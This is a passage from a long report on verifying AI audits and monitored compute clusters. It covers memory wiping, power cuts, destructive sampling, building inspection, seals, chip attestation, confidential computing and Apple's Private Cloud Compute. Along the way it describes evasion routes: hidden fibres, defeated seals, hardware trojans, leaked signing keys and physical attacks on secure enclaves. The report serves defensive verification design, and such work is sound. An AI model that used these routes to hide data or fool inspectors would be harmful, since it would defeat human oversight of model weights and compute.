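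Timing memory reads could in principle replace the unplugging. By Cankaya's figures, a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. The difference is about ten times the random variation on a carefully tuned connection. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most related methods need a probe very close to the memory, and fitting one to every server would be expensive.

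The one-millisecond deadline in samdorey's calculation is deliberately generous, to make sure that a cheat could not recompute a label even with that much time. It would be far too long to use as a real time limit for answers. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so an accomplice up to 100 kilometres away could answer in time.

An audit facility is already disconnected, and the prover can fill its three racks with noise at the same time. A monitored cluster is harder to test because the prover has to keep an archive of recorded traffic, which might hold a hundred thousand or more times as much data as the servers' memory. Overwriting the archive with noise would destroy the records, so the verifier would have to disconnect it during the wipe. The verifier would then have to check what the servers load from it, since an undeclared file could be among the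 records.

A small trusted circuit in each device would remove the need for timing. An abstract in the research archive CPS-VO describes such a design for simple microcontrollers and says it needs only 0.4 per cent more hardware. Rivals would first have to agree on who makes the circuit.

### Memory that stays unfilled

The fill reaches only the capacity that the relying party knows about, so somebody still has to search the machines for hidden drives.

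Even some declared memory cannot be erased, because the erasing program, the drivers and the operating system need space to run. samdorey expects to get this below 1 GiB with a minimal version of Linux. If that figure applies to each tray, an eight-rack unit with 144 trays would have up to 155 gigabytes unerased, enough for two copies of a 70-gigabyte model. The unerased memory on a single tray could hold millions of encryption keys, and neither more queries nor a full read-back would find them. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the program's working memory in the checksum, since its contents should be predictable. This is much easier on a sensor than on a server with accelerator drivers.

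The fill also misses the spare cells of flash drives, so old data can survive there while the drive passes the test. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish these proofs from data destruction, because the proofs are designed to displace malware and are not guaranteed to stop a laboratory from recovering data by examining the chips. A successful fill therefore proves at most that a drive has been cleared, and clearing is the weakest of NIST's methods. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey lists them as an unsolved problem.

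### Cutting the power, destroying parts or keeping the machines

Software that only overwrites memory does not help a distrustful outsider. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) describes a free program that protects a computer's owner from someone who restarts the machine and copies what is left in memory, but an operator who wanted to keep the data would not run it. The outsider can instead watch a power cut, the destruction of a part or a locked door.

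| Method | What it deals with | What the relying party has to ensure | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling with noise | Declared memory, except a small remainder | No help from other machines | Fill speeds on H200 accelerators. Timed queries that tell servers apart exist only on paper |
| Cutting the power | All volatile memory, declared or not | Nobody cools or removes the memory, and no battery remains | Decay tests on ordinary computer memory, not on accelerators |
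| Destroying memory parts | Whatever goes into the grinder | Nobody misses or swaps a part | Routine for drives and flash, on paper for AI racks |
| Keeping the machines on site | Everything inside them | Guards for as long as the secret matters | On paper for AI clusters |

For an audit facility, a watched power cut seems better than a noise fill for clearing volatile memory. It clears small secrets as well as large ones, including any in the space the erasing program occupies, and the relying party does not need to know how much memory there is. NSA's rule requires an hour without power, which is only a little longer than samdorey's estimate for the noise fill. Someone still needs to measure how long an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory holds its data without power, which a laboratory could do fairly cheaply. The noise fill is more useful in a monitored cluster, where the verifier may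 want frequent checks without sending people to thousands of servers.

Neither method clears flash reliably, so the flash has to be destroyed or stay where it is. Grinding up drives is cheap compared with the price of an AI rack. Destroying high-bandwidth memory costs far more because it means destroying the accelerator as well. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, each accelerator costs about $55,000, including its share of the other equipment. If the power cut erases this memory, the parties can save the accelerators and destroy only the drives and the flash chips.

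If the machines stay on site, nobody has to prove that their memory has been erased. They also cannot send anything out if they are switched off and locked away. Reusing them in later audits is less safe, because a secret from an earlier audit could leak through the new verdicts. The inspectors may also object to leaving their machines with the company, which could take them apart to recover the test prompts or study how they work. The inspectors would probably want to wipe the machines themselves first, and the company would have to make sure that they could not copy the weights while doing so.

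## Inspecting the building and the hardware

Someone has to inspect the site in person, because a noise fill cannot overwrite an undiscovered drive and a network tap cannot record traffic on an undiscovered cable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors, six for challenge inspections, which the verifier can demand when it has a suspicion, and five for tamper-proof cameras. They expect such a regime to work, partly because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the whole site's electricity cut off. That would stop forbidden computing in a monitored cluster, but it would not help a prover who fears that its weights are still stored on a flash chip.

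A full inspection works inwards from the walls to the chips.

| Step | What it can find | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the building with its drawings | Undeclared rooms, ducts and openings | Most things inside finished concrete | Repeated visits during construction |
| Tracing cables and pipes | Undeclared links, forgotten ports | A fibre hidden inside another object | Labour |
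| Sweeping for transmitters | Active transmitters, electronics in bare walls | Silent devices inside racks | Labour, and some downtime |
| Opening servers | Undeclared drives, cards and antennas | Altered chips | Downtime |
| X-raying boards | Extra or substituted parts | Changes to a chip's circuits | Downtime, and a trusted board for comparison |
| Destroying a random sample | Hidden chips, many altered circuits | The subtlest changes, and everything outside the sample | About $4 million per rack |

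### Checking the building against its drawings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with the first step. Its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) explains the procedure, called design information verification. A state sends preliminary drawings once it has decided to build. Agency staff study them long before anyone pours concrete, and inspectors may photograph the empty moulds. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans, measure the rooms and look for anything missing from the drawings, such as an extra pipe or vent. They return periodically and when the operator changes the building.

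In a datacenter, the same visits could reveal a duct to the building next door or a fibre laid in the floor. Without such visits, the United States found in the 1980s that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, partly in concrete sections cast away from the site. The Americans eventually replaced the top floors, using their own workers.

*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) found that inspectors still worked mainly with hand tools, blueprints and their own eyes. A laser scanner with a range of about 80 metres was a better tool. Its software compares two scans of a room and highlights changes of a few millimetres. At the time the IAEA owned three of these scanners, and perhaps 30 of its roughly 250 inspectors knew how to use one. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification*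 (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors have used laser scanning since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent nuclear fuel. They scan each new stretch of tunnel from a fixed position, and later check it for changes with a faster mobile scanner.

A laser scan shows only what an inspector could already see. Bean and colleagues suggest ground-penetrating radar for buried structures. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues list infrared imaging among the IAEA's tools, and it might reveal the heat of electronics behind a panel. Either method could find a hidden room or computer, but probably not a single optical fibre in a concrete wall.

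The method also can't be used on a datacenter that has already been built. For an audit facility, the parties could avoid the problem by building a free-standing room inside a larger hall, so that people can walk around it and look underneath. A monitored cluster is usually too big for that, so the verifier has to rely more on enclosures around the racks.

Equipment that arrives ready-made causes a similar problem. *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors* points out that inspectors normally check reactor components at the construction site, before they become inaccessible, but that the main parts of small modular reactors can be built in factories. AI racks also come from factories. The IAEA's guide allows for technical visits to suppliers in such cases, and a datacenter verifier could ask for similar visits, but the supplier would have to agree.

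### Cables, pipes and transmitters

Inspectors next follow every cable, conduit and pipe that crosses the boundary and compare them with the declared list. They can do most of this while the machines run. The check should catch a forgotten management port or a maintenance firm's modem, but a deliberately hidden optical fibre is much harder to find. According to MIRI, such fibre is less than a millimetre thick and can be concealed in practically any solid object.

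A fibre can leak data even if it isn't connected to a computer. Commercial sensing systems shine a laser into a fibre and detect vibrations along kilometres of it, at frequencies up to 50 kHz. A server could therefore send a signal by vibrating an unused fibre, with the receiver far outside the building. Inspectors should have unused fibres removed, not just unplugged.

A sweep for transmitters uses two kinds of instrument. A radio receiver picks up unexpected signals, but it cannot find a device that stays silent until the inspectors leave. A non-linear junction detector sends out a radio signal and detects the distorted echo from semiconductors, so it finds hidden electronics even when they are off. It is of little use near a rack, which is full of semiconductors, so it is best used before the racks arrive. The radio search is worth doing twice, with the racks off and with them running,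 because a hidden device may draw its power from a server.

After the sweep, Cankaya would leave sensors in place to detect radio and sound. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, to protect the prover.

### Opening and X-raying the machines

Opening a server is the simplest way to find an ordinary part that should not be there, such as an extra drive. It is also fairly cheap. A $4 million rack that lasts five years loses about $2,200 in value each day it stands idle. If inspectors needed a day per rack, opening all of the roughly 1,400 racks in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost around $3 million in lost use, plus the inspectors' wages and any damage.

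X-rays can find an extra chip hidden under another one or inside a connector. Electronics firms already detect counterfeits by comparing X-rays of parts with those of known-good examples, and MIRI notes that the SL5 draft requires X-ray examination. However, an ordinary X-ray of a board cannot show individual transistors. The comparison also fails if the reference board comes from the same compromised factory, since both boards would contain the same implant.

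### Destroying a random sample

A laboratory has to take the chips apart to look inside them, which usually destroys them, so the inspectors can do this only to a sample. The rule for checking records applies here too. The table assumes a cluster of 1,389 racks and a laboratory that never misses tampering in a rack it examines.

| Racks tampered with | Chance that 10 racks reveal it | Racks needed for 95 per cent | Cost of that sample |
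|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 89 per cent | 14 | $56 million |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | About 60 | $240 million |
| 1 per cent | Just under 10 per cent | About 270 | $1.1 billion |
| One rack | 0.7 per cent | About 1,320 | $5.3 billion |

Ten racks cost $40 million, and inspecting them would deter only large-scale tampering. If the laboratory recognises tampering only half the time, even the 89 per cent chance of detection falls to 65 per cent.

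Inspectors can improve their chance of finding altered hardware, for the same money, by taking single trays from many racks instead of whole racks. A rack has 18 compute trays, so the $40 million that buys ten racks would buy 180 trays. If 1 per cent of all trays are bad, this sample has an 84 per cent chance of including at least one, even if the bad trays are all in 1 per cent of the racks. If the cheat has altered only one tray in each of those racks, the chance drops to about 10 per cent, the same as for ten whole racks. Inspectors would need to sample the switches and power equipment separately. MIRI also suggests concentrating on components that are cheap to replace and make good hiding places.

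The inspectors would rather take the parts home, where they have unlimited time to study them. The prover would struggle to accept this for hardware that has handled its secrets, because the flash chips may still contain some of them. One solution is to pick the sample when the racks are delivered, before anyone uses them, but that misses any later tampering.

The prover can use the same method to check hardware that the verifier supplies for an audit facility. If it needs one rack, it can ask for ten identical ones, choose one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. If the verifier has altered one of the ten, the prover has a 90% chance of finding it, provided its laboratory can recognise the alteration. Destroying nine racks would cost $36 million, so the parties would probably prefer to build the audit machines from smaller units.

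MIRI is unsure whether destructive inspection favours the inspector or the cheat. Its intuition is that a capable agency would do much to deter tampering, because the cheat cannot know what the laboratory would miss.

### Whether a chip matches its design

Chips are the hardest part of the hardware to verify against the operator's declaration. An AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors or more, and several companies in different countries may contribute to it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known ways to check a chip during design and manufacture, and concludes that none is enough by itself. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey when discussing highly capable attackers, and give three kinds of attack as reasons why no single check is enough.

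- Chip designers license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and a block can contain a hidden function. The finished chip then matches its design perfectly, so comparing the two reveals nothing.
- A factory can change the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout as it was. Cankaya writes that researchers have demonstrated such a change and that it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.
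- Someone can put a different piece of silicon into the package after the genuine one has passed its tests.

A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is installed. Industry secrecy makes checking even harder. Ilhan and colleagues therefore propose several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral authorities that could examine confidential manufacturing data.

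Destructive analysis can detect some changes to a chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion, calls it the most potent technique and cites an experiment by Puschner and colleagues. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and another team found 37 of them by comparing the files with electron-microscope images of the real chips. The three it missed were all in the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. Current AI accelerators have much finer features, and the method works only if the inspector trusts the design file. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the original design code as an open problem.

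Experience in nuclear arms control gives little reason for optimism about verifying hardware. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Whether only the boundary has to be trustworthy

Cankaya's approach does not depend on trusting the chips. If a malicious accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure and all its traffic passes through a tapped fibre, then however it behaves, it has no way to send information to anyone outside. Both sides must instead inspect the parts that control where signals can go, such as optical splitters, data diodes and enclosures, which are simple enough to examine. A splitter can be just two strands of glass fused together, and if a proper examination would destroy it, the parties can swap in a spare and send the original to a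 laboratory. More complex devices at the boundary, including the taps, have to operate under observation by both sides.

This is a good way to verify the claim of no outside communication, because inspectors can examine walls, glass and metal instead of working out what billions of transistors do. It still requires limits on covert channels, because an altered chip may transmit much better than a standard one.

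That answer does not work for the claim of no retention, because a boundary limits what leaves while the hardware stays inside, and retention matters most when the hardware is removed. Someone who can replace a chip inside a package could also add a flash chip to it. The declared memory would pass a noise fill and a power cut would erase the volatile memory, but the weights would remain in the hidden flash, which splitters and diodes would not reveal.

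The relying party could X-ray or destroy samples to look for such memory, with the limits described above. Or it could forbid any component that can store data from leaving intact, so that it again has to guard a boundary but doesn't have to know what is in the chips. In a monitored cluster the hardware stays in place anyway, and any data stored inside must still pass the taps to get out.

### Between inspections

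A datacenter needs guards day and night, because someone can plug in a cable in seconds and leave no trace after pulling it out. Staffing a single guard post around the clock takes about 1,100 eight-hour shifts a year. IAEA inspectors spend about a hundredth of that time at the average site. In 2023 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,300 sites, or about 11 days per site, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

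Seals on server cases, rack doors and unused ports can reduce the work of inspection. A seal should make it visible afterwards that something was opened, though it does not keep anyone out. MIRI suggests casting the verifier's devices in clear resin with reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' random pattern beforehand, and a cheat would struggle to copy it. This reveals tampering done after manufacture, but not during it.

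In the 1990s and 2000s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied hundreds of types of seals, including some for nuclear use, and found ways to defeat all of them, mostly within minutes and with simple tools. Expensive seals were not reliably better, and it helped inspectors more to learn what an attack on their particular seal looked like. A state can practise on as many copies of a seal as it wants, so Cankaya treats seals as one layer among several and does not expect complete protection against tampering in the near future. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design.

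There are few comparable public tests of inspection cameras, but experience shows that their view is easily blocked. The IAEA's guide describes a case in which builders expanding a store for spent nuclear fuel parked a crane in front of the surveillance system. Inspectors had to walk through and take measurements to confirm that nobody had altered the routes into the store. An operator who wanted to cheat could stage a similar obstruction, a power failure or a broken lamp. The agreement should therefore specify what happens after a gap in the recording, for example that inspectors open every rack the camera had covered.

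The SL5 draft requires two-person integrity in its most sensitive areas, so that nobody is alone with the equipment. It also requires entrances that prevent a second person from slipping in behind the first. Thiergart and colleagues designed these measures to stop a disloyal employee. The two-person rule does not reassure a rival unless one of the pair works for the relying party, because two employees of the same operator can both be following orders to cheat.

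Exit searches are difficult because a memory card weighs less than a gram and an ordinary metal detector can miss it. At an audit facility, staff could change clothes on the way in and out and carry nothing through the door. A large datacenter with hundreds of workers and regular deliveries can't do this nearly as well. A covert adversary may still hesitate to rely on couriers, since catching one would expose the operation.

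Large clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 hardware faults a day. Not every fault requires a new part, but each replacement brings in unexamined hardware and sends used hardware out. The verifier could keep a stock of inspected spares under its own guard on site, have its staff watch each replacement, and store or grind up the old part.

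### Inspectors as a risk to the operator

An operator who agrees to all this has to let in people who may work for a rival's intelligence service. An inspector could plant a device, remember what was on a screen, or note where the guards are weakest. The instruments are also a risk, because a laser scanner records the layout of a whole room and X-ray images can reveal a board's design.

IAEA inspectors may keep sensitive photographs at the inspected site under the agency's seal and consult them on the next visit. A datacenter operator could demand that scans and X-rays be stored the same way, though this makes the work slower. Bean and colleagues found that inspectors badly needed their reference material during an inspection, when it was often locked away somewhere else.

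Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, the state may have its own officials accompany the inspectors as long as this does not delay or obstruct the inspectors. Cankaya adds that the prover may insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

Managed access lets the operator restrict what inspectors see. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, allows a state to protect commercial secrets in this way if the inspectors can still confirm that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In a datacenter, the inspectors would choose which racks to open, and the operator could cover screens, keep the inspectors' own electronics out and shut down each rack before the inspectors open it. Shutting down a rack clears its volatile memory, which protects the operator's secrets but also erases any traces of a forbidden job,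 so the inspectors would have to rely on recorded traffic for evidence of what the rack had been doing.

Delay between announcing an inspection and starting it is a bigger problem at a datacenter than at a nuclear site. For nuclear sites, the IAEA's guide distinguishes visits with 24 hours' notice from visits with two hours or less. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can collect with a swab long afterwards, but removing a drive takes a minute and leaves no such trace. The verifier should therefore have guards at the exits before it announces an inspection.

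Operators can also misuse their right to object to particular inspectors. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors and refused to provide early design information for new facilities. The agency reported that both hampered its work. An AI agreement could limit how many inspectors each side may reject and require the machines to stay off, under guard, until an acceptable team arrives.

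## Proof supplied by the chips themselves

Inspectors would have less to worry about between visits if each machine could prove which software it was running. Many processors and AI accelerators already offer some proof through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software on its machine. Cloud companies use attestation to reassure customers who never visit the datacenter.

### How attestation works

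1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software can ask the chip to sign something with the secret key but cannot read it.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of start-up software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on up to the operating system and the AI program.
3. A protected register accumulates the hashes. Software can add to the register but cannot set it back without a restart.
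4. The relying party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the contents of the register, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.
5. The relying party checks the signature and compares the register with the published value for the approved software. If they match, it sends its secrets, encrypted so that only that machine can read them.

The update in step 3 is

new value = H(old value, H(next piece of software))

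where H is a hash function. Changing one byte in any piece changes every later value, and a malicious program that loads late cannot remove the record of its own loading.

This proof is reliable only if the chip's signing key has not leaked and its hardware measures the software correctly. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic to protecting AI models and user data while a model runs, calls for the service provider to guarantee both. Anyone with a leaked key can sign a report that passes verification but misstates what software the machine is running.

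A matching hash also identifies only the software, so somebody still has to study the program to learn what it does. This is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. Reviewers can then read the source and calculate the expected hash themselves. Otherwise they have to work backwards from machine code, which is much slower.

### Confidential computing

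Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory nothing else on the machine can read, not even the operating system's core or the cloud company's management software. The processor also disables debugging tools inside the area. Intel's SGX protects a single application this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

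AI models need accelerators, so the protection has to extend to a second chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. Some accelerators have their own isolated environment. They receive the weights and prompts in encrypted form, decrypt them in private memory, and disable memory dumps and performance counters while they run. An accelerator without these features can instead become an extension of the processor's environment. Their guide does not cover the links between accelerators, although a large model usually has to run on many of them at once.

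NVIDIA's current Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that the accelerators' memory isolation and code checks rely on the trusted environment in the neighbouring processor. A flaw in the processor can therefore expose the accelerator as well. The researchers mention Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes this dependence. They also describe a weakness that current products do not address, in which an attacker extracts data by combining several operations that are each permitted.

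The connection between the processor and the accelerator is improving. Intel (2026) describes TDX Connect, which encrypts the traffic between them and lets the accelerator access protected memory directly. It requires a recent Xeon 6 processor, updated software and an accelerator that supports the same standard, so many existing servers cannot use it.

### What a report proves about the two claims

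Suppose the approved software contains a driver for one network card and none for any drive, and blocks new code from loading after start-up. A valid report is then good evidence that the machine's software opens no connection except through that card and writes nothing to disk. It is weaker evidence of what the machine does in the following weeks, because the chip measured the software only when it loaded, and an attacker might later take over the running program through a bug.

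The report says little about anything the chip did not measure.

| Question | What attestation shows | What else the relying party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the approved software start? | Yes, if the chip is honest and its key is secret | Confidence in the manufacturer |
| Does that software open a connection or write to disk? | Nothing beyond the software's identity | A review of the code and its settings |
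| Can the management controller send data by itself? | Only if the controller has its own attestation | Cable tracing |
| Is a hidden device copying data inside the case? | No | Opening the machine |
| Did the report come from the machine in this room? | No, since another machine could answer over a network | A disconnected room, and a record of each chip's identity |
| Are there other machines that send no reports? | No | A search of the building |
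| Does the chip do what its design says? | No | Destructive inspection, with its limits |

Attestation can therefore support both claims for one declared computer, but not for a whole facility, because an operator could run a thousand attested servers and also hide an unattested one.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most ambitious public use of these methods is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, and that even Apple's staff cannot see it. PCC has to be online, so Apple does not claim that it is air-gapped. The promise concerns data retention and unintended outgoing data.

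The user's device encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers only after checking that those servers run publicly listed software. The servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for logging in to repair a machine. They also have no general logging system, and can send out only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. This restriction is sensible because logs might contain confidential data, but it makes faults harder to diagnose.

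Two mechanisms limit how long the server retains request data. While the server is running, its software deletes the data from each request after answering and periodically recycles the memory areas that handled it. At every restart, a security processor called the Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the data volume and never saves them, so nobody can decrypt what the server wrote there before the restart. This version of "no persistent storage" relies on encrypted drives and a lost key. The restart gives the stronger assurance, because deletion works only if the software has no bug that leaves a copy behind.

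Apple also publishes the hash of every software release in an append-only log, from which it cannot remove an entry unnoticed. It promises to release the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available. This strongly deters Apple from spying on phone users, since it would eventually have to publish any spying code it had run. An AI company lending its weights to a rival would want to examine the software before the session, because publication up to 90 days later could not undo a theft of the weights.

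### What outsiders can and cannot check

Researchers can download the software, compare it with the log and run a slightly modified version on a Mac. They can also study how Apple's devices use the service. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that iPhones and Macs follow the PCC protocol and that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with a service that keeps nothing, but a server could also store every request without using it in later answers.

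The service did not fully match its documentation. A device presents a long-lived token to show that it may use PCC, and a one-time token for each request. According to Apple's documentation, the service checks that the one-time token comes from the long-lived one. Dittmar and colleagues mixed tokens from two Macs, and the requests still worked. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers also accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The published source code contains a check for the signature, but Apple had apparently not switched it on.

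These findings show why a reviewer needs to know the settings as well as the code, though none of them shows that Apple keeps anyone's data. Apple releases only part of the source, and the builds are not reproducible, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer much of the rest. Dittmar and colleagues also stress that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request it has read, so the server's software has to do it.

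Outsiders have found serious bugs in that software. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker write files with full privileges and redirect data that the system reports about itself. Such a flaw threatens both claims. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, lists a possible leak of sensitive information from PCC servers running versions before 5E290.3, and may describe the same bug. Apple's openness evidently helps people find such problems, but a server with an undiscovered bug produces the same valid report as a sound one.

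The hardware is harder for outsiders to check. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and examines the server again when it reaches the datacenter, with an outside observer present. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process. These measures give customers useful assurance, but a rival state would want to choose the observer and take its own images.

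### PCC in other companies' datacenters

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's datacenters. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, but it no longer owns all the datacenters or makes all the chips that PCC uses.

Apple added two safeguards that would also be useful in an agreement between states. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can quietly add or swap a server. And for any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part whose integrity everything else depends on, here a chip with a signing key. Apple said at the announcement that the service on Google Cloud would gain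 its full protections only gradually, during a summer preview.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and its partner developed open-source software for the layer that runs the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer as well.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs on its TPU accelerators. Google says that only attested programs run on the trusted machines and that administrators cannot get into them. Amazon's Nitro System is also designed to keep Amazon's own staff out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders may find such restrictions hard to verify, but that a third party has verified Amazon's.

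### The record of flaws

Confidential computing has needed frequent repairs. In its report for 2024, Intel counted 1.8 times as many firmware vulnerabilities in AMD's confidential-computing technologies as in its own. For 2023 to 2025, it put the difference at 77 per cent.

Intel has an obvious interest in this comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* (2025) advised scepticism but noted that readers can check the figures in public databases. A count also doesn't measure how serious the flaws are, and it rises when people look harder. In 2025, engineers from Google and Intel spent five months examining two features of TDX. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that they found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. Most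 companies would not invite a competitor's customer to search that thoroughly. The result suggests that less closely examined products contain more flaws than their published totals show.

Researchers also published physical attacks in 2025 that defeated leading implementations. Intel issued a security bulletin about one of them, TEE.fail, that October. Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so a product can do everything its maker promises and still fail against someone with physical access to the machine. In April 2026 Intel issued another bulletin about a possible disclosure of SGX keys, which can make a false report look genuine.

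Apple counts a skilled attacker with physical access among the threats to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Its main defence is to hide which user a request comes from and to let only a few servers decrypt it, so an attacker who breaks into one server sees only a small share of requests and cannot target a particular user. This works well with millions of users, but it would not help in an audit facility that holds one company's model on three racks, because the attacker would know exactly where the model is.

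### The manufacturer as a party to the agreement

A relying party that accepts a chip's attestation must also trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer could issue a valid certificate to a chip that produces false reports, or its government could order it to. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple and Google are all American, so China would have an obvious reason to reject reports from their chips, and the United States would have the same reason to reject reports from Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features on AI chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but they call untrusted suppliers a severe problem and say that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

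Open designs remove part of this difficulty. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists two open-source projects for roots of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan. Anyone can study these designs, but it is hard to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Public study also turns up mistakes. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Caliptra among the projects in which Anthropic's AI-driven bug search produced findings.

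Rivals could also adapt Apple's rule about two roots of trust and require signatures from two chips, one made by each side. A false report would then require both chips to be wrong. However, a security chip can measure only the software that the server sends it. If the server sends the chips one program and runs another, the second signature adds no protection, so inspectors would have to examine the wiring between the server and the chips.

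### A further layer for an owner who controls the building

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that nobody has to rely on it alone. In the SL5 draft, attestation is one layer of security inside a shielded site. Walls and guards keep out physical attackers, which deals with most of the threats that commercial threat models ignore. Attestation protects against other threats, such as a hacker who changes the software remotely or an employee who loads an unapproved program.

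This reply is convincing for an AI company protecting its own weights. It is less convincing for a monitored cluster, where the suspect owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed. Even so, attestation could make large-scale cheating harder. If the verifier has registered every chip and expects a separate report from each, a prover who wants to divert 10,000 accelerators has to falsify reports for all of them. A physical attack that takes hours per machine would be impractical on that scale, but exploiting a software flaw that works on every machine would still be practical. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved software problem. Even if the verifier knows which system software is running, it still has to work out what the AI program on top of it does, and where the models and data are, when the prover may have disguised them.

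### Audits inside attested machines

Attested machines could also carry out the audit, with software that controls what information leaves them. In the opening example, the company and the inspectors would first agree on an audit program and read all of its code. The machine would prove that it was running this program and nothing else. The company would then send its weights, and the inspectors their test prompts, each encrypted to a key that exists only inside the protected environment. The program would run the tests, release a verdict in the agreed form and delete everything else.

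Neither side would have to show its secrets to the other's staff. The arrangement could also make retention easier to handle, because any weights the machine wrote to a flash chip would be encrypted, and the key would be lost when the power went off. The limit on what a verdict can reveal stays the same.

The arrangement is only as trustworthy as the chips, and in the example the inspectors bring the servers. They could have spent months alone with the servers and extracted the signing keys, in which case the company would receive a clean report from a machine built to steal its weights. If the company supplied the servers, the inspectors would have the same reason to doubt the report. Attestation therefore helps most when neither side has ever had sole access to the machines. Baker and colleagues still list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that need to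 be built.

The company could reasonably use attestation in the audit and still keep the locked room, the watched power cut and the grinder for the flash chips. These precautions cost some money and take a few hours, but they are the only protection for the weights if the chips produce false attestations.

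## Isolated and diskless computing already in use

Most of the precautions in that audit are already routine somewhere. Governments have run isolated datacenters for decades, and an American weapons laboratory used to move half a supercomputer between secret and open work in about an hour. But in almost every case, the people who needed the assurance either ran the machines themselves or trusted the authority that inspected them.

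### Classified clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has run datacenters for Top Secret US government work since 2014, and others for Secret work since 2017. AWS calls them air-gapped because nothing connects them to the internet or to its commercial datacenters. Agencies reach them over classified government networks that extend to offices and military bases around the world, so the air gap surrounds a worldwide network with many thousands of users. On 30 June 2026, AWS also launched a cloud for companies that do classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*).

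On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that it had set up with AWS. Restricted Data is the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the materials in them. NNSA (2026) describes the cloud as the first to receive an "enterprise authorization" for such data. The cloud connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites, so its isolation depends on the links between them, as it does for the multi-site network in the SL5 draft. The announcement gives no details of these links or of any testing.

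Google sells an isolated cloud that customers can install in their own buildings. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that it works without any connection to Google. Someone downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive, and checks its SHA-256 or MD5 hash before installing it. Researchers broke MD5 in 2004 by making different files with the same hash, so SHA-256 is the safer choice for a customer who worries about tampering. With either hash, a customer who distrusts Google would still have to study the software itself.

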